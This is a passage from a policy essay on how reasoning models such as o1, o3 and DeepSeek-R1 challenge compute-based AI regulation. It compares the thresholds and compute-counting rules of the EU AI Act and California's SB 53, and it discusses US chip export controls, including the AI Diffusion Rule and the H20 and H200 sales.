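Caputo argues that the EU's compute threshold matters more in practice than its wording suggests. On paper it only creates a presumption, and a model can also qualify in other ways. But the EU's AI Office cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, and it is unclear which old models count as general-purpose (he asks about GPT-2 and GPT-3). The compute figure is the only firm cut-off, so officials will use it to decide where to look. He expected them to fill the gaps by watching a few well-known companies, which would stop working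 if the field became crowded.

Caputo also thought that reasoning models might escape the cut-off unless officials stretched the phrase about "cumulative" training compute "quite far". But a sentence of Recital 111 that Heim and Koessler quote counts computation across the activities intended to improve a model "prior to deployment". Without any stretching, that covers RL. It also covers text that one model writes to train another, as Ord recognised when he treated inference inside training as training compute. It doesn't cover the compute that a finished model uses to answer customers. Caputo's criticism therefore applies to o1's long thinking but not to the training that made that thinking useful.

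His other objection to the Act's wording is that it covers a "model", while the danger may increasingly come from systems or agents that developers build around a model. METR's tests of o1-preview had already shown how much that surrounding software can matter.

### What Caputo proposed to monitor

Caputo's first proposal is transparency. Where a few companies still lead, regulators should find out what those companies are doing. If there are too many companies to cover, regulators should follow the methods behind progress, since there will probably be fewer methods than companies, and examine similar models as a group.

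He then looks for inputs that could replace pretraining compute:

- **Data.** A company that trains on a lot of data, or on sensitive data such as biological research, would have to report it and submit the model for testing. A government or private body could also hold the most dangerous datasets and admit only vetted researchers. Caputo doubts that data will be the main constraint, because models can now write training data.
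- **Inference compute.** Cloud companies would report customers who spend more on running a model than its developer spent on training it, by some set margin, unless the customer is trusted or has permission.
- **Ideas.** Governments could restrict new algorithms as they restrict nuclear secrets. Caputo mostly rejects this, because it would stifle research and because o1's secrets lasted only a few months.

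Ord's figures for a model of GPT-4's size show a problem with the inference proposal. He assumes that such a model trains on about 10^13 tokens, and that processing a token takes roughly the same compute in training and in use. At its higher setting, o3-preview wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle, or 5.7 billion for the 100 semi-private puzzles. That is about 0.06% of the tokens used in training, so the best-known case of heavy inference would not have come close to triggering a report. A popular chatbot, however, would pass its training compute after ten billion ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens each, and Ord notes that leading commercial models usually do pass it.

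Total inference compute measures a model's popularity, so to catch intense use, a regulator would need a limit for each task or customer, which requires much closer monitoring. Caputo admitted that his scheme was more intrusive than counting training runs, and that it would fail if dangerous abilities did not need extraordinary amounts of compute.

His last proposal, to give regulators more capacity, holds up better because it does not depend on which input matters. He wants governments to hire technical experts, forecast how the technology could change and build cheap automated tests. Smaller developers could get their models tested for free and receive a safety accreditation that attracts customers or lowers their insurance costs. He warns that a state with these powers could abuse them.

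### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler had already answered part of this criticism before o1 existed, by treating a threshold only as an "initial filter" that triggers closer study. A developer could drop early precautions if tests showed its model was harmless. Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not they have done any harm.

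Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Newsom's veto, applied this defence to o1. It argued that without a threshold, governments would have to test every new model, which would be expensive for start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that obviously pose no danger. If training compute became a worse guide, it said, lawmakers could also count RL or inference compute, or cover any model "with similar capabilities" to those above the threshold. The article called the last option "a bit of a fudge". That option is also partly circular, because a regulator has to test a model to know whether its capabilities are similar.

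The filter defence works well for harmless models above the threshold, because further testing clears them, but less well for dangerous models below it, which nobody is obliged to test. o1 and o3 are relevant only to this second kind of mistake.

Heim and Koessler had forecast that better post-training would not let models "leapfrog" several generations of scaling. Epoch AI's rough central estimate is that o1's reasoning training was worth about ten times more pretraining compute, or half a GPT generation, which is consistent with the forecast. Heim and Koessler had also suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to leave room for better post-training, a margin about the size of o1's gain. For the EU, this would mean a threshold of 10^24, which they described as very cautious and said would probably cover many harmless models.

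DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case because it falls under the EU threshold with or without its RL compute. Caparelli Piochi's conference poster, *The Inference Gap*, puts the model's training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and cites R1 as proof that capability no longer tracks training compute. Adding the roughly 5% that DeepSeek used for RL leaves the total below 4 × 10^24. A threshold with Heim and Koessler's margin would have covered R1.

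The three models show that a filter set at 10^25 can miss a model about as capable as some that it catches. This evidence does not show that the filter let a dangerous model through, since R1 matched o1 mainly on mathematics and programming, and OpenAI had rated o1 only "medium" for biological risk. It is a good reason to lower or update the threshold and to add another way to cover models, such as the EU's power to designate a model whatever its compute, but not to drop the filter.

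### Tests of the predictions

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's claims during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has an interest in the answer because it proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups published test results by the model's estimated training compute and the number of tokens it wrote. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

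He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, almost exactly the reciprocal of Ord's 0.7. But the two token counts he gives differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within Ord's range.

The plateaus matter more for thresholds. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher with the same number of tokens. He concludes that this slightly weakens Ord's worry about a 10^24 model performing like a 10^27 one. He thinks thresholds are still useful but should allow for gains from inference. The result is limited because the study leaves out repeated sampling, the method behind o3-preview's best ARC-AGI score, and because scores on any test with a maximum of 100% will flatten near the top. On most of the tests, the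 number of tokens that models could use before their scores levelled off also rose over time.

ARC-AGI offers a small example that supports Ord on the price of the first human-level systems. Even with 6 samples, o3-preview cost about $27 per puzzle at ARC Prize's latest price, compared with about $5 for a person. But AI systems may not cost more than people for long. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a more conservative calculation. At those rates, a system that costs 100 times a human wage would match the wage in 13 to 17 months.

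Developers have spent the new compute on both training and inference, and outsiders cannot tell in what proportion. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites an estimate of four units of inference compute for every unit of training compute. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Neither figure distinguishes compute used for longer thinking from compute used to serve more customers.

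The clearest evidence of compute growth within training is xAI's Grok 4, whose post-training Ord puts at about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold before counting any pretraining. Ord thought the model had improved little for the money, which he took as "inconclusive" support for his assumption that deployment would matter more. A law that counts all training compute would easily cover a run like Grok 4's, but one that follows Heim and Koessler and counts only pretraining would ignore half of its compute.

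Ruiloba Portilla found only indirect signs of the AlphaGo Zero cycle. Developers increasingly build models smaller than would make the best use of their training budget, so the models are cheap to run. Falling prices also make it cheaper to generate training text. The cycle needs these conditions, but they do not show that any company has made it work.

The survey *Beyond Training* (September 2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and that none imposes duties based on inference. The EU's code of practice does tell developers to take inference into account, as Ord points out, but only once a model is covered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that counting inference would still leave a gap, because developers can train a small model to copy a stronger one and stay under the threshold.

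Caparelli Piochi's proposals are narrower than Caputo's and easier to carry out. Developers would declare the maximum reasoning customers can request per call and test for dangerous abilities at that level. Regulators could then learn what long reasoning adds to a model without monitoring its users. Declarations would not work for downloadable models because users set their own limits, so he would have developers publish the information with the model instead.

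## o1, o3 and US controls on chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By January 2025, one stated aim was to keep "countries of concern" from training advanced AI systems on American chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Like the compute thresholds, that aim was based on the assumption that a better model needs a bigger training run.

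o1 and o3 put the assumption in doubt, and people drew opposite conclusions. If cheap RL and longer thinking can produce a large improvement, a country with few chips may keep up anyway, and the controls matter less. But reasoning models use far more computing every time they answer, so a country with few chips may fall further behind, and the controls matter more.

### DeepSeek and the case that chips matter less

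DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview and less than seven weeks after the full o1. R1 came close to o1 on the AIME. Its reinforcement learning stage and the steps around it took about 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first version of the controls.

Export controls cannot easily stop training runs this small. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation. Amodei repeats the figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* but warns that it may be wrong. If the work divided perfectly among that many chips, they could have finished the final training runs for R1 and its base model in about two and a half days. A company needs many more chips for experiments than for the final run.

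Chip controls also don't stop ideas from spreading. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but DeepSeek worked out a similar one and published it within months.

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, a 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the controls may be speeding up the Chinese progress they were meant to slow, because scarcity has pushed engineers in China to use limited computing more efficiently. It adds that overly broad controls reduce American companies' sales and do little for American leadership.

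Amodei disputes the claim about scarcity. He thinks DeepSeek was not far behind its American rivals in chips, though they had perhaps two to three times as many. American companies had also been cutting costs without an imposed shortage. He notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. DeepSeek could therefore have become this efficient without scarcity, though scarcity may still have contributed.

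### The case that chips matter more

Lennart Heim, who had co-written the main defence of compute thresholds, had moved to the research organisation RAND by the end of 2024. At that time he discussed the export controls with Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, and the host Jordan Schneider in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. "Test-time compute" is another name for inference compute.

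Heim gave the example of replacing a model that answers in one second with a reasoning model that takes ten. Each answer would occupy the chips for ten times as long, so a company that could have served 10 million people might serve only 1 million. It would collect less revenue and less data from its users, and so have less money for the next generation of chips. AI systems also help with AI research, so a company with ten times the computing power could run ten times as many of these assistants. Schneider concluded that inference scaling made the case for export controls "even stronger", and Heim agreed.

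Miller noted that the purpose of the controls changes if the concern is a rival's capacity to run models rather than to train them. A government worried about training can say which kind of model it does not want a rival to build. If it is worried about running models, the controls are about the rival's whole economy, because the same chips have many uses. Heim thought the reasoning behind the controls had been changing for years. He recalled that the discussion in 2022 hardly mentioned frontier AI, which became part of it only from 2023.

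The inference argument is much stronger for mass use than for a few important tasks. At ARC Prize's latest price, o3-preview's most expensive setting cost about $4,560 per puzzle. DeepSeek priced its own chips at $2 an hour, so $4,560 would rent one for about 2,300 hours. On that rough basis, 50,000 chips could handle more than 500 such problems a day. A country short of chips could not give every office worker a reasoning model that thinks at length, but its intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories could still use one. Toby Ord made a similar exception for thieves who steal a model and want only a few answers from it.

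Miller also raised evidence that China was not short of chips. AI chips were reportedly cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, and most large Chinese technology companies, except ByteDance, had not increased their spending on data centres as steadily as American ones. He thought this could mean either that chips were plentiful or that demand was weak. If demand was weak, reasoning models could increase it, because each user would need more computing.

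Amodei reached the same conclusion as Heim with a different argument. He argued that when a new method halves the cost of a given level of ability, companies spend as much as before and get a better model. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have those chips. If China could get them too, both countries would have such systems, and China might be able to put more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead, perhaps for a long time. He called the export controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier.

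Amodei also argued that export controls could keep out millions of chips even if tens of thousands were smuggled through, because a company can hide purchases worth $1 billion but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. This argument does not depend on reasoning models and would apply to any method that made training cheaper. Amodei had argued for stricter controls a few weeks before R1 appeared, and his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek.

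### What Heim and Amodei said about reasoning models

The ChinaTalk conversation covers reasoning models in general and mentions o3 only in its subtitle. Heim's tenfold example was, if anything, small compared with o1-preview's and o3-preview's runs on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

Heim also predicted that DeepSeek, academics and others would find new ideas in test-time compute over the following year, because the field was young. DeepSeek released R1 within weeks. He also expected bigger models to reason better, and the findings of Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's later study match this.

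Heim was less convincing on theft. He said that stealing a model's weights could let a country reduce or even bypass its need for chips. That is true of the chips needed for training, but the country would still need chips to run the model, and Heim himself argued that running reasoning models takes a lot of compute.

Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" o1, at similar scale and with similar results. The results were similar on mathematics, but nobody outside OpenAI can check o1's scale. Amodei did not mention o3, though OpenAI had announced it more than a month earlier. Better evidence for his argument about rising spending came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and a chart indicated that o3 had used about ten times as much RL compute as o1.

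Dario Amodei described January 2025 as a "crossover point", when several companies could build good reasoning models because RL was still cheap, and said this would "rapidly cease to be true". That prediction was too strong, since MiniMax later trained a reasoning model with only about half a million dollars' worth of RL. But the leading companies did raise their RL spending quickly, as xAI did with Grok 4, and the best models became expensive to build.

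Heim also argued that DeepSeek's success did not prove the controls had failed. He said the first rules were badly drawn, and Nvidia's slightly altered chips escaped them until October 2023. DeepSeek had also reportedly bought 20,000 A100 chips before the rules tightened. Heim argued that controls affect how many chips a country has after several years, and that a training run on about 20,000 chips was still possible. This is plausible, but it could be used to explain away almost any Chinese success unless someone says when the controls should start to have an effect, as Amodei did by naming 2026 and 2027.

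### Training chips and inference chips

Training a model and running it make different demands on a chip. Training needs a great deal of calculation, and the chips have to exchange results quickly. A trained model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and a record of the text so far from memory, so the speed of the memory often limits how fast the model can write.

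The October 2023 controls mostly restricted chips based on how fast they could calculate. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates far more slowly than its best chips but has fast memory. The controls, written to prevent large training runs, still allowed the sale of this chip, which was well suited to running reasoning models. Amodei described the H20 as less efficient for training but more efficient for sampling (generating text), and wanted the government to ban it.

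Officials had already closed part of this gap, perhaps unintentionally. In December 2024 they restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Heim thought this would hurt deployment more than training, since companies such as Huawei need the memory for their own chips, but he did not think the documents gave that as a reason.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

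On 13 January 2025, a week before R1, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious chip rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It divided the world into three groups:

- Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips without restriction.
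- Most other countries could buy the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips each for 2025 to 2027, or twice that if they signed an agreement with Washington. Approved data-centre companies had larger allowances, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count.
- For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, officials would normally refuse a licence.

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted models trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best openly published model on common benchmarks. That test depends on a fairly steady relationship between benchmark scores and training compute, which o1 had weakened.

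According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), approved data-centre companies could not train the most advanced models outside the allied countries without permission, but the rule explicitly let them rent out chips for inference. This would change only if the government put the same limits on data centres in the United States. As written, the permission did not exclude Chinese customers, though another clause barred China's military and intelligence agencies. The caps on chips per country still limited how much inference anyone could do abroad, but the rule allowed inference, which Heim thought reasoning models had made more important.

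Another provision allowed the same companies to fine-tune a controlled model outside the allied countries if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train it. Outside estimates put the RL for early reasoning models under 20%. The rule does not specify whether RL counts as fine-tuning. If officials had decided that it did, a company could have done all of o1's reasoning training outside the allied countries. RL on the scale of Grok 4's would have far exceeded the limit.

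None of this shows that the drafters had o1 in mind. The White House fact sheet mentions neither inference nor reasoning models. The opening of the rule's preamble lists "reasoning" only as one of the abilities in which AI has improved, and attributes expected further progress to the "scale and efficiency" of models. The law firm Gibson Dunn described the rule's targets as frontier models and the computing power "to create them" in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

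The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. On 12 May 2025, three days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* reports considerable opposition to the rule from US allies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The older controls on China stayed in place.

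### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia said officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

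On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25% fee to the government, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now consider each application to sell the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China, where before they would normally have refused. The exporter has to show, among other things, that:

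- the chip stays below a limit on processing performance and another on memory speed;
- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders;
- total sales of that chip to China, measured by processing performance, are no more than half of its sales for use in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory has checked the chip's specifications;
- military and intelligence users will not get access, either directly or over the internet.

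The limit on memory speed matters for inference whether or not officials chose it for that reason. The word "inference" appears once in the rule, in a requirement that the buyer control its customers' remote use of the chips for both training and inference. The rule does not mention reasoning models. Trump's stated reasons were jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" but did not name any changes.

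By Heim's argument, the cap on sales is the most important condition, because inference depends on the total number of chips. The cap is generous. If Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China, ten times as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly had. Sales on that scale would bring China much closer to the millions of chips that Amodei wanted to keep from it.

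The rule covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when it came out, so anything Nvidia has launched since then does not qualify. China may not want the older chips. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had described China as "rejecting" the H200. If Chinese companies turn down chips that Washington is willing to sell, Chinese policy limits their computing as well as American policy does.

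## How California's SB 53 and the EU's guidelines count training compute

Lawmakers in California and officials at the European Commission had tied safety duties to the size of a training run, so they could not ignore reasoning models as easily as the officials who wrote chip export rules could. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on how the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and California enacted SB 53 that September.

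Under both texts, a developer adds the compute used for RL before release to the compute used for pretraining. SB 53 names neither o1 nor o3, but experts whose work informed the bill cited both, and legislative staff cited o3. The Commission based its guidelines on the AI Act's phrase about "cumulative" training compute, which lawmakers wrote before o1 existed, and not on either model.

### What Newsom's experts made of o1 and o3

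When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three academic leaders for advice on regulating frontier AI: Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Their working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio; Peter Salib, who had co-written the Lawfare essay on o3; and Helen Toner and David Evan Harris, who had testified alongside William Saunders.

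Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. They took no position on any bill. They wrote that capabilities had improved rapidly since the veto, and gave the benchmark results of o1, o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. They attributed the improvement to inference scaling and left out RL. They also took R1 as a sign that inference scaling had made AI cheaper to build. But DeepSeek had shown that it was cheap to train a model to think at length, and longer thinking makes each answer more expensive.

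Bommasani and colleagues were more accurate than Saunders about the programming olympiad. o3 did reach a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems within the normal limit of 50 submissions. But they wrote that OpenAI had entered o3 in the contest, when OpenAI had only tested the model on the problems afterwards.

The final version added evidence closer to the harms that lawmakers worry about. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This evidence supports regulation better than a score on grid puzzles does, but it is still a test result and a company's forecast. A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included o3, found only modest and uncertain help for beginners.

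### What they advised on thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues described four measures lawmakers can use to decide which developers a law should cover. These are the size of the company (its number of employees, for example), the compute used to train the model, the model's abilities (its results on tests of dangerous skills), and the model's impact (its number of users). They compared these measures by how early the figure is known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

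Training compute does well on all three counts. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results have to wait for a finished model and user numbers for its release. Even so, they advised against using training compute alone. It takes no account of how many people use a model, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Two further reasons bear directly on o1 and R1:

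- Developers were shifting compute from training to inference.
- Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to copy a stronger one, and training on machine-written text had made the accounting complicated.

The working group concluded, as Heim and Koessler had, that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the draft, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), had listed efficiency gains, distillation and inference scaling as developments that could make a threshold obsolete, but still held that lawmakers had to set one. Other commenters disagreed about how much to rely on compute, but all of them acknowledged serious flaws. The working group strengthened its criticism of compute-only thresholds in the final version.

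### From "sudden leaps" to a narrower bill

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on the working group's recommendations. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) began their analysis for a 16 July hearing with the objection that there is too little evidence to justify regulation. They responded with the International AI Safety Report's evidence dilemma, including the warning that waiting may leave society unprepared "if sudden leaps in AI capabilities, and their associated risks, occur", and repeated the passage later in the analysis.

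o3 appears in a different part, as a sign that AGI "may not be far away". The staff wrote that the "recently released" o3 had done well on tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and had beaten human experts in certain cases. Their footnote cites OpenAI's April announcement, but the wording is very close to Bengio's January note, which was about the unreleased December version. If the staff took the claim from Bengio, they credited the model on sale with results that it did not reproduce on ARC-AGI.

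The analysis also says that AI progress "owes mostly" to increasing the resources used for training, so frontier models are generally those that take the most compute to train. OpenAI's o1 had put that assumption in doubt. The analysis also lists R1 as a frontier model, although by outside estimates R1's training compute was less than 4% of the bill's threshold. The staff described that threshold as a speed, access to 10^26 operations per second, but the bill counted the total operations used in training.

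SB 53's drafters saw that the compute threshold might fail. The July version of the bill let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" from 2027 and allowed the use of measures other than compute, such as a model's capabilities. Once a developer had trained one model above 10^26 operations, its safety protocol and transparency reports also had to cover its other foundation models, or explain why some were left out. A small reasoning model like o1-mini would therefore have been covered if its developer had also trained a model above the threshold.

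Legislators removed both provisions before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes made to meet opponents' concerns in its 11 September analysis. The bill no longer covered models below the compute threshold, and the Attorney General lost the power to change the definition. Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Removing the two provisions left the law more dependent on a single compute figure, which the working group had advised against.

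The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. It approved the final one 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. In his signing statement, quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), he called the law a "blueprint for well-balanced AI policies", almost the same phrase the working group had used. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president co-led the group, calls the law the culmination of a yearlong rethink.

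### How SB 53 defines a frontier model

SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data to produce general output and adaptable to many tasks. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or on floating-point numbers.

Under the next paragraph of the law, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The law firm Orrick reads the clause the same way in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Heim and Koessler, by contrast, advise counting only pretraining.

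An invented example shows when the clause matters. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then spends 5 × 10^25 on RL:

1. Pretraining alone reaches 60% of the threshold. A law that counted only pretraining would not cover the model.
2. SB 53 adds the two figures. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is 10% over the threshold, so the law applies.

The developer in this example uses almost as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as leading companies were starting to do in 2025. Early reasoning models used far less for RL. If RL adds 20% to the pretraining figure, counting it changes which side of California's 10^26 threshold a model falls on only if pretraining used between about 8.3 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If RL doubles the total, that range starts at 5 × 10^25. Grok 4 is the best real example. Ord put its RL compute at about 10^26, roughly equal to its pretraining.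 Pretraining alone would put the model roughly at California's threshold, while the law's method puts it at about twice that.

o1 was almost certainly too small for either method to reach 10^26. SB 53 therefore closes the gap that opens when RL becomes expensive, but not the gap that o1 and R1 exposed in 2024 and early 2025, when a little RL greatly improved a model of ordinary size. It does not mention distillation or machine-written training data either, though the working group had named both as problems.

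### How the EU adds up compute

The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure. Under Recital 111, the total includes all compute used to improve a model before release, so it covers reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model).

The European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 include an annex on how to calculate training compute, but they are not law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

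Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can push a borderline model over the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining, 1 × 10^24 on RL and 1.5 × 10^24 running an older model to write training text. Including the last item raises the total from 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, to 1.05 × 10^25, and the presumption applies. A developer can calculate this only for text it generated itself. DeepSeek could not have known how much compute OpenAI's models used to generate the answers that ended up in its pretraining text.

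The two approaches compare as follows:

| Compute | California (SB 53) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| RL and fine-tuning before release | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Changes by another company | No separate rule | Can make that company the provider |
| Running the model for users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

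According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, a company must notify the Commission during training if it can reasonably foresee passing the threshold. A company planning a large RL stage may therefore have to include that stage in its compute estimate before the stage begins.

### When changing a model makes you its provider

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that downloads somebody else's model and trains it further becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into training the original model.

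If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further, the second company becomes a provider. Its further training used 40% of the original compute, which is above the one-third threshold.

The company that modifies the model has to document only the modification, meaning the extra compute and data. But the original model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it already counts as a systemic-risk model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that becomes the provider of such a model by modifying it has to meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

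Developers such as OpenAI do not disclose how much compute their models took, so the second company sometimes cannot find out or estimate the figure for the original. The guidelines then replace the one-third figure with a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

California has no equivalent. The total in the same example is 4.2 × 10^25, well under 10^26. Even if the total exceeded 10^26, the second company would probably not be covered, because SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model. A company that adds a little training to another developer's frontier model does not seem to meet this definition.

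The one-third rule exempts the many businesses that make small changes. It would also have exempted an outside developer who trained a base model the way DeepSeek trained V3 to produce R1. That training took about 5.5% of the GPU hours spent on pretraining, a sixth of the rule's threshold. The RL behind o1 probably fell below the threshold too. So the rule is least useful for the kind of improvement that made o1 famous, a large gain from a small amount of extra training.

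Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each staying below the one-third threshold. If three companies each add 9 × 10^24 FLOP to the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model, together they add 90% of its original training compute. The Commission has some room to deal with such cases because it treats its figures as indicative and says it will always need to assess cases individually.

### The compute that neither text counts

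Both totals count compute only until release. They include the inference a developer uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, but not the inference used when a customer runs the finished model, even for the same length of time on the same kind of problem.

o3-preview's two ARC-AGI scores show what this leaves out. The model had the same training compute when it scored 75.7% as when it scored 87.5%, so a regulator who knew only that figure would have no reason to expect different results.

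Ord's rule of thumb suggests how large the gap could be. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold, and a customer runs it with 100 times the usual inference compute. With Ord's weight of 0.7 for each tenfold increase in inference, the model should perform like one trained with about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. SB 53 would still count only 9 × 10^25. This rough estimate assumes that the model keeps improving over the whole hundredfold range, as o1 did on the AIME.

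The effect on a covered model is smaller, because the developer has to assess it anyway. California requires large developers to describe how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. They can test the model with very long reasoning, but the law does not require it.

### Duties that do not depend on compute

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report on each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. The threshold for all these duties is 10^26 operations of training compute. For smaller models, the law only encourages developers to report incidents.

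Compute matters less once SB 53 covers a developer. The developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and the law sets no compute threshold for these modifications. Large developers define the term in their own frameworks, so a short RL run that greatly improved a covered model could require a new report. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally to the state, normally every three months. These summaries partly address Ord's worry that a company could greatly improve a model in private.

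The EU has more routes that do not start with compute:

- **Designation.** The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria that include test results, the size of the training data and the number of users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model that the threshold has missed.
- **General-purpose duties.** The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act itself defines such models by the range of tasks they can do, so the figure is only a guide.
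- **Rules on uses.** The Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk, whatever the size of the model.

The EU's threshold of 10^23 covers far more models than California's 10^26. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's threshold. In February of that year, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) had found no known model above California's. The EU's general-purpose rules would therefore have covered R1, while SB 53 would not. Because DeepSeek released R1's weights under an open licence, it would have needed to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, not the technical documentation required for closed models. The Commission could also designate a model like R1 as posing systemic risk, if it noticed the model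 and was willing to act. Nicholas Caputo doubted that the EU's AI Office could examine enough models to do this.

### Objections, and the position in 2026

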